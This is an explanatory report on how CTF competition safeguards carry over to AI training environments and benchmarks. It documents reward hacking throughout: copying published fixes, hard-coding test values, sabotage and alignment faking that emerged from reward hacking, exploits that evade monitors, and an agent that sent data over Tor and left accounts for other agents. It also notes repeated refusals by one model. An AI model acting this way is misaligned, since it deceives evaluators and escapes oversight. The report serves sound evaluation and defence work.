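CTF-Dojo, the collection of 658 archived challenges, uses competition problems to train agents. The challenges come from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025, and each runs in a container that agents can attack. According to *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, an expert can take an hour to set up one challenge by hand. An AI model wrote the set-up files instead, taking half a second per container. An automatic test checked whether each container started and its service answered on the network, and about 98% of the challenges passed three times in a row.

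Two AI models then attempted the challenges and produced 1,006 successful runs on 274 of them. The developers kept at most two runs per challenge, dropped those that were too long, and trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on the remaining 486 runs. The largest model's average score on three CTF benchmarks rose from 22.0% to 31.9%.

This was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, and the developers left RL to future work. But selecting examples by their result has a similar effect. In the illustration above, 9% of the successful attempts use the shortcut, compared with 1% of all attempts. If a model learned to imitate those successes perfectly and the developer repeated the process, the share of all attempts that use the shortcut would go from 1% to 9%, then 50%, then 91%.

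CTF-Dojo's developers accepted a run because it produced the flag. A run therefore counted as an equally good example whether the solver exploited the intended flaw, exploited a different one, found the flag in a readable file or recalled it from an old write-up. Milner and colleagues, whose method traces flags to their source, criticise CTF-Dojo for never checking how a run obtained the flag before using it for training.

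The developers took precautions against some shortcuts. They gave the models published write-ups as hints, but removed the flags first and deleted the hints from the finished runs. Two developers checked a fifth of the runs for remaining traces of the hints. The developers also varied the network ports and file locations between attempts. Where a challenge generated its own flag, they created a new one each time, which prevents a model from succeeding with a memorised flag, but only on those challenges. None of these measures would reveal a flag that the automatic set-up had left exposed.

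Nobody knows how many of the 486 runs used a shortcut. In Milner and colleagues' tests on other challenges, 16% of recovered flags had neither a demonstrated exploit nor supporting reasoning. The same share of these runs would be about 80. The limit on length may have raised the share, since shortcuts are often brief. The improvement on the benchmarks doesn't answer the question either, because those benchmarks also accept any correct flag, so a model that had become better at finding exposed flags would score higher too.

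### Does the habit affect other behaviour?

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) examines whether a model that learns to exploit loopholes also becomes misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions in unrelated situations.

"Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" describes an experiment in which researchers taught a pretrained model about particular loopholes, either through invented documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with RL on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training in which those loopholes worked. As expected, the model learned to exploit them. It also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and tried to sabotage code, including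 the code for the study itself.

Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent. Three measures worked better: preventing the reward hacking, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that exploiting the loophole was acceptable. With this last method, called inoculation prompting, the model still learned to reward hack, but the wider misalignment largely disappeared. A plausible explanation is that a model with permission to use a loophole doesn't learn to act against its developers' wishes.

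The study shows that reward hacking can lead to wider misalignment in realistic environments, but not how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers had told the model about the loopholes. This made it much more likely to try them.

Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce the result with open models and found that the wider effect was inconsistent. In the runs with invented documents, the larger Olmo model became significantly more misaligned than a comparison model trained with the loopholes closed. A smaller Olmo model misbehaved in 65% of cases in a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but its comparison model had also drifted towards misalignment. In runs that combined the documents with the prompt, the largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned.

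They also found that, before any RL, the documents alone increased misalignment in two of the four models. MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen no such increase. Some of the misalignment in these experiments may therefore come from reading about reward hacking rather than from being rewarded for it.

Two later experiments tested ideas related to inoculation. In *Countdown-Code*, a sentence in the training prompt told two small models about a loophole, and they exploited it in nearly every attempt. When the researchers removed that sentence, the models almost stopped exploiting the loophole. This suggests the behavior depended on the prompt, although the models would presumably resume it if a user's prompt mentioned a similar loophole.

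*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested documents instead of a prompt. It trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. It then trained the model with RL on coding problems with incorrect tests. The documents did not protect the model against wider misalignment.

### What developers have found during training

Developers' accounts of real training runs describe many of the same mistakes as CTF write-ups. During early training for *Maco-RL* (2026), models retrieved official fixes from a repository's history and copied finished code from a folder left over from an earlier build. In evaluations, they also found copies of the target code in a parallel folder. The developers removed these files and protected the tests from changes. CAISI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have described coding agents that learned during training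 to pass tests without doing the work, for example by writing the expected values directly into the code.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained across 147 environments and reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. The problems included leaked reference answers, solutions that agents could recover from the environment, lookup tables, and tasks where a constant answer always earned some reward. It isn't clear how many fixes closed a loophole the model had already used, so the figures don't show how often it found unintended solutions. But the developers evidently had to repair most of their environments during training.

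Barber and Denain's interviews suggest such problems are normal. They spoke or wrote to 18 people at frontier laboratories, newer AI companies and firms that build environments. Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important measure of quality. One founder said checking for reward hacking takes "many many iterations". It was still a top concern even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

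The interviews cover a small group of people who sell or buy environments. They give no loophole rates, but they explain why builders might miss loopholes. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and the hard part of producing more is supervising the contractors who write them. One estimate puts the computing cost of training on a task at about $2,400, so a builder who saves money on checking can easily waste more on training than they saved.

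### Where the comparison with competitions fails

A CTF has perhaps 20 or 40 challenges, and its organisers know the author of each one. A training run can include thousands of tasks, many of them generated automatically or bought from other companies. A few organisers could read every write-up from a CTF in a weekend, but they could not read 25,000 transcripts after every training step.

In a security competition, rival teams normally keep their solutions to themselves until the event ends, so one team's discovery doesn't help the others. In RL, each rewarded discovery of an easier route changes the model that makes all the later attempts, which makes those attempts slightly more likely to use that route. Copies of one model may try similar approaches and be slow to find an unusual route, but once one attempt succeeds, that similarity helps the route to spread.

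Competitors also share norms. Players argue about whether searching another team's leftover files is fair, and some report a broken challenge instead of using it. An organiser can apologise, disqualify a team or congratulate it on a clever trick. Models learn about such norms from their training data, and in a response to METR, o3 described its cheating as not matching the user's intentions. But an automatic grader that checks only the result doesn't reward a model for following these norms, and it rewards the model for ignoring them whenever that helps it pass.

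Shortcuts have longer-lasting consequences in training. People learn from shortcuts too, but a player who gets a flag from a settings file knows it was one author's mistake. Training stores the habit in a model's weights, so it persists in later tasks and, if nobody corrects it, in the released product. According to Barber and Denain, developers also use successful runs as examples for training other models, so a shortcut can pass from one model to the next.

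Finally, some CTF players publish write-ups, although they don't have to, while AI companies keep most training environments secret. Builders can still sell the same environment to several companies, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. A single unnoticed loophole could therefore affect models from several companies that never share their findings with each other.

### The case for finding loopholes in training

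Training also gives developers advantages over competition organisers. Developers can record every attempt, stop the run, repair the environment and return to a copy of the model saved before the problem began, whereas organisers can't make players forget an unintended solution. A loophole that would have caused trouble after release may also do little harm if it appears in training, where the developer can correct both the environment and the model.

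Reinforcement makes loopholes easier to notice, because a shortcut that starts in 1% of attempts can grow to 50% and leave thousands of examples. Some developers try to find loopholes sooner. Xiaomi screened environments for *MiMo-V2.6* with a "hack agent", which found exploitable routes that had not appeared in training. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before RL starts, when reward hacking will begin. It tests its predictions on programming problems that give full reward for passing either the proper tests or a weaker check.

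Developers can also withhold the reward when they detect a shortcut. In the illustration, if a monitor catches a share *d* of the shortcuts, the shortcut's average reward falls to 1 − *d*. The intended approach earns 0.1, so the shortcut keeps becoming more common unless the monitor catches more than 90% of cases. If each detected shortcut instead receives a penalty as large as the reward for a success, the average is 1 − 2*d*, and the monitor has to catch more than 45%.

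*ImpossibleBench* reported detection rates from 42% to 89%. In the example, these would be too low for withholding the reward to work, but usually high enough for a penalty to work. The required detection rate falls as the agent gets better at the intended approach. If that approach succeeded half the time, withholding the reward would work with a detection rate just above 50%.

These calculations assume that the detection rate stays the same during training. If a monitor catches one version of a shortcut but misses another, the agent will keep earning reward for the missed version, which will make up a growing share of the shortcuts it takes. Golechha and colleagues observed models that appeared to work on the problem honestly in their visible reasoning but then exploited a loophole. This happened more often when the researchers strongly penalised the model for moving away from its original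 behaviour. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed many of these cases, so the developers would also have had to check the models' actions.

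## Which competition practices carry over to AI evaluations and environments

Most of the precautions that CTF organisers take have a counterpart in AI work, where their effects are easier to measure. Evaluators can run the same model on the original and repaired versions of a task, and several have published the difference. CTF organisers can't repeat a competition with the same players, who would remember the answers.

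### Trial runs instead of playtesting

A CTF author might have two people test a challenge before release, while the builder of a task for AI agents can run agents on it hundreds of times and then read the transcripts. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends pilot runs in its checklist for benchmark builders. If agents keep failing a task that seems easy, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, those may contain shortcuts. The developers of CVE-Bench found one of their loopholes this way.

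Pass rates alone don't reveal every fault, as a review by AISI's Science of Evaluation team showed. The team analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models' ten attempts at each of 71 private CTF tasks. Many transcripts were longer than 10,000 words, so the team couldn't read them all. They read a sample from ten tasks and noted anything odd. They then checked how common the oddities were by counting messages and tool calls, searching for key phrases, and having GPT-4.1 classify individual messages.

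One model, labelled B4, refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It usually typed the refusal into the flag-submission tool, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. B4's pass rate alone would not have distinguished these refusals from a lack of skill.

The team was looking mainly for faults that make a model seem weaker than it is, and it read only failed attempts by hand. A search for unintended solutions has to focus on successful attempts. The team also confirmed that no transcript was short enough to show that the model had guessed the flag immediately or that the grader was broken, but a shortcut that took a few more steps would have passed this check.

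Such reviews are affordable. Having GPT-4.1 check 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement cost about £30. At that rate, checking all 6,390 would cost about £2,100, though the actual cost would probably be lower because successful transcripts tend to be shorter. Having people confirm the results is likely to cost more.

CAISI did search for cheating. It started with AI reviewers that were deliberately too strict and flagged, for instance, every internet search or every success that differed from the reference solution. People checked these cases, and CAISI then narrowed the criteria to reduce false alarms. Disagreements between reviewers helped it find unclear instructions.

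CAISI recommends that benchmark builders supply solutions in a standard format, because its reviewers were more reliable when they knew the intended solution. It suggests sharing the solutions only on request, since agents could find publicly available ones. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a later joint paper with AISI and other evaluators, which sets out a method for building such reviewers. AISI has also worked with Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, a free tool for analyzing transcripts.

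### Auditing a benchmark before use

Auditing means looking for everything an agent could do, not only what it happened to do in a trial run. The organisers of the Cyber Grand Challenge audited their scoring formula in this way when they worked out what a team would score by doing nothing.

Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular benchmarks, including Cybench. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant skill or fail despite having it. Seven had checks that could misjudge the result. Developers left gaps in their reporting on all ten, and for eight they did not acknowledge weaknesses in the design or implementation.

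Some of the errors were large. In τ-bench, which tests customer service agents, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, and the right response is to leave the booking records unchanged. An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks and so scores 38%, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o. KernelBench tests whether models can write programs for graphics processors. Its tests covered too few kinds of input, which inflated the share of programs judged correct by about 31 percentage points.

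Thirteen of the 46 web browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, stopped working because the real websites they used had changed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points, the largest drop that 13 broken tasks out of 46 could cause. CTF organisers avoid such changes by keeping a challenge's software at one exact version, but benchmark designers can't do this with websites that other people run.

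A person has to work through a checklist again for every new benchmark. Wang, Li and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (2026) automated this work in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study a benchmark, list its flaws, and try to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them.

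Even these results are minimums. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an earlier audit by the Berkeley team in which the exploit for OSWorld reached 73%. In the later paper, the OSWorld exploit exceeded 90%.

The audit measures how much of a benchmark an agent can exploit if it tries, not how often agents cheat in practice. BenchJack had instructions to look for flaws and could study the whole benchmark beforehand. Its exploit worked on nearly every task in SWE-bench Verified, but CAISI found successful cheating in only about 0.3% of its logs from that benchmark.

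In the Berkeley study, a second coding agent tried to fix each benchmark, and almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack searched again, it found new ones. Only four of the repairs reduced the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half. Similarly, when GitHub staff closed one route at Ekoparty in 2022, players found others.

The team repeated the process on four benchmarks with sounder designs. The share of vulnerable tasks fell from nearly 100% to under 10% within three rounds, and reached zero on OSWorld and WebArena, a web navigation benchmark. Many of the other benchmarks ran the agent and the grader in the same environment. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that developers need to redesign these benchmarks, because no small repair can separate the agent from the grader.

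A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploits. Claude Code, an AI tool, carried out both the attacks and the repairs, so it may have overlooked the same flaws in both roles. An auditor based on a different model, or a person with unusual expertise, might find more.

Researchers are also auditing training environments, as in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026). An audit is more useful there because it can find a loophole before a model learns to use it.

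### Isolation and leftover answers

CTF organisers isolate players mainly to stop them from interfering with one another, whereas evaluators isolate agents mainly to keep them away from published answers. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding tool company Cursor, shows that isolating agents can have a large effect.

Jain used an AI auditor to review 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro, without indicating which attempts had passed. The auditor classified 63% of the successful attempts as ones where the model had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. Jain then removed each code repository's history and blocked internet access except to sites that supply software packages.

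| Model | SWE-bench Pro, open | SWE-bench Pro, isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point. Cursor has an interest in promoting its own benchmark, which it builds from private code, but Composer 2.5, the model that lost the most, is also Cursor's.

These figures suggest that preventing cheating gives a better estimate of skill than disqualifying solutions obtained by cheating. Only 37% of Opus 4.8's successes were its own work, so counting every retrieved fix as a failure would have lowered its score to about 32%. But it scored 73% when it could not look up the fixes, so it could evidently solve many of the tasks on which it had copied, although it may have remembered some fixes from training.

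Isolation can also make a model look weaker than it is. Part of the drop in Jain's experiment may come from the loss of legitimate help, such as online documentation. CAISI found that agents in its own evaluations used the internet mostly to install software packages. On security tasks, they also read documentation and consulted FactorDB, a public database of factored numbers, as a human CTF player would.

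CAISI has therefore taken its coding evaluations fully offline, but it lets agents in its security evaluations install packages and visit approved sites. It will continue to monitor which sites agents try to reach, in case these limits are wrong.

Evaluators also need to tell one another which limits they use. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. It learned this only from transcripts other evaluators had published, because the benchmark's documentation did not state a clear preference. CAISI would like benchmark developers to state what access agents should have and what rules the instructions should contain. Its parent body has also drafted general guidance on benchmark evaluations, and CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited public comments on the draft until 31 March 2026.

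AISI deliberately allowed internet access in the security evaluation that led to its July 2026 incident, because agents needed to download tools and AISI wanted to know what they could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. During the incident, general security monitoring raised an alert only after the agent had begun sending data through the anonymity network Tor. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run.

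In the same incident, one agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them, much as CTF players find leftover accounts on shared machines. Giving each agent a fresh machine can't prevent this if the agents can leave things for one another on the internet.

### Rules and their enforcement

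CAISI rewrote its CVE-Bench instructions to permit source code downloads and require models to use the named flaw. The old instructions had warned models that they would "fail the interview" if they looked up public exploits.

The new instructions put each rule in a separate, labelled block and keep hints out of these blocks. They still forbid looking up exploits or detailed analyses of the flaw. If a model uses a general attack instead of the named flaw, the task ends and the attempt counts as a failure.

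CAISI advises evaluators to state all the rules they intend to enforce and no others. Otherwise, a model that interprets a vague rule generously may outscore an equally skilled model that interprets it strictly. CAISI's new instructions reduced false alarms in its transcript reviews, but it has not published a comparison of cheating rates under the old and new instructions. Other studies found that instructions greatly changed some models' behaviour but hardly affected o3's.

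Evaluators therefore need to enforce the rules as well. If violations are rare, CAISI suggests finding them in the transcripts and discarding the affected attempts. If they are common, an AI judge can check every attempt and mark violations as failures. Discarding an attempt instead of failing it can greatly change the result, as METR (2026) found when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The table shows METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol under three scoring rules.

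| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. Counting an attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, and Jain's results suggest that this assumption is often wrong. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of the model's abilities.

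CTF organisers can disqualify a team and still rank the others, but an evaluator who disqualifies many of a model's attempts may have too few left to measure anything. AISI cites METR's evaluation as an example of how cheating can invalidate results. It adds that checking for cheating slows its own work, at a time when evaluators may be under pressure to keep up with rapid releases.

Enforcement has another drawback in training, because shortcuts that the monitor misses are still rewarded. Wang, Li and colleagues cite several studies in which detectors were unreliable, and recommend removing flaws before any agent runs. This avoids the problem for known flaws, but developers still need a way to notice any that the audit missed.

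### New versions of a benchmark

A CTF organiser who releases a revenge challenge usually leaves the original available so that teams who solved it keep their points. Benchmark developers can replace the faulty version because models aren't competing for prizes.

CVE-Bench 2.0, which fixed the two loose checks described earlier, is the best-documented example among security benchmarks. The fixes led to two drops in success rates, and Zhu and colleagues interpret the larger one as correcting an overestimate of about 33 percentage points. They say cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement.

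ddkang lists further changes that had no separately measured effect. The benchmark now generates its secret values when a task starts, in case the old ones end up in the training data of new models. The developers also allowed more time before a task fails and fixed a fault that could make the result depend on whether the application or the grader started first. These two repairs should make the results more consistent, and may allow some honest attempts to pass that would previously have failed.

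Scores from different versions of a benchmark are not comparable, so evaluators have to rerun old models on the new one. The evaluation company Vals AI did this for CyberBench v1.1, which replaced v1. Vals AI kept the same 60 tasks but reran the models on offline machines, with a grader that is harder to manipulate. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also revises SWE-bench Pro to make it harder to game.

Old copies of a benchmark can remain in use after its developers repair it. Jain's copy of SWE-bench, for example, dated from before the developers removed later fixes from the repositories' history. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center hid the history and blocked GitHub in its own copy of SWE-Bench Pro. It warns that the official copies may still be vulnerable and that the Center's repairs may be incomplete.

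Two organisations can therefore publish scores under the same benchmark name even though only one of them prevented models from accessing the answers. In Jain's experiment, preventing access changed scores by 14 percentage points for Opus 4.8 and about 21 for Composer 2.5. CTF organisers rarely face this problem because everyone plays on the same servers at the same time.

### Secret checks

An agent can't tailor its answer to a test it doesn't know about. CAISI suggests adding hidden tests to coding tasks, such as ones that use different values from the visible tests. This should catch an agent that has written the expected answers into its code. In *SpecBench*, every model did worse on hidden tests than on visible ones.

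Official bodies can also keep a whole test secret. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, has launched a programme to test AI models on data they can't have seen in advance. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme will begin with models that process both images and text.

But outsiders can't look for mistakes in a test they can't see. After users of SWE-bench discovered that agents could find fixes in the repositories' history, they could work out how this had affected the public ranking because the benchmark's developers publish the transcripts behind the ranking. If the tasks and transcripts had been secret, the developers would have had to find the fault and assess its effect themselves. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, secrecy also led some teams to misunderstand what the organisers were measuring.

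As a compromise, CAISI proposes that evaluators publish transcripts for a representative part of a benchmark and keep the rest secret. If they can't publish any transcripts, they can still describe the access they gave agents and how they checked for cheating.

### What replaces the players

A popular CTF has thousands of players with different knowledge and habits, and some of them explain their solutions afterwards. AI evaluations have no equally good source of information about unintended solutions.

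A competition player who writes about an unintended solution usually recognises it as one and explains why it worked. Evaluators have a transcript of every attempt, including the failures, but it records the agent's actions, and evaluators have to interpret them. Asking the agent for an explanation is not a reliable substitute, since the models in AISI's study often failed to acknowledge what they had done.

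An automated audit can make many attempts to break a benchmark, but those attempts are less varied than a crowd's. BenchJack's published results, for example, all come from one coding agent.

The closest equivalent to write-ups may be the public fault reports that people file with a benchmark's developers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* cites two such reports about the original benchmark, one from 2025 on information leaking from the repositories and one from 2026 on reward hacking through the repositories' history. Outsiders can file these reports only if they have access to the benchmark. They don't have access to private training environments, so developers who use those environments must rely on their own reviews or on the companies that sell them.

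Players also complain when a challenge is broken, whereas an agent may keep looking for another way to pass. AISI is now adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that agents can solve it by the intended route. These checks help find some of the faults that players would report in a competition.

Unlike disqualified teams at the 2026 RITSEC CTF, a model cannot appeal. If an AI reviewer wrongly labels a model's solution as cheating, the label will stand unless a person checks it. The model's developer could object, but only if the evaluator shares the transcript.

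| Practice | Use in competitions | Use for AI | Strength of evidence in AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playtesting | A few people attempt a challenge before release | Trial runs with agents, then transcript review | Moderate. Reviews have found shortcuts and other faults, but nobody knows how many they miss |
| Auditing | Organisers look for ways to game the scoring | Checklists and agents that search for flaws | Strong for finding flaws, weak for showing that none remain |
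| Isolation | A separate sandbox for each player or connection | Restricted internet access and removal of leftover answers | Strong for coding tasks. Scores fell by up to 21 points, though some of this may be lost legitimate help |
| Clear rules | Published rules, with disqualification for breaking them | Explicit instructions, enforced in scoring | Mixed. Instructions affect some models much more than others, and enforcement can distort the score |
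| Repairing a challenge | A corrected version or a revenge challenge | A new benchmark version, with old models rerun | Moderate. CVE-Bench scores fell by up to 32.5%, but single repairs often leave other routes open |
| Secrecy | Organisers withhold some details of the scoring | Hidden tests and private benchmarks | Moderate. Hidden tests expose weak solutions, but outsiders can't check them |
| Explaining solutions | Players publish write-ups | AI review of transcripts and public fault reports | Weak as a replacement. Reviewers miss cases, and private environments get no public reports |
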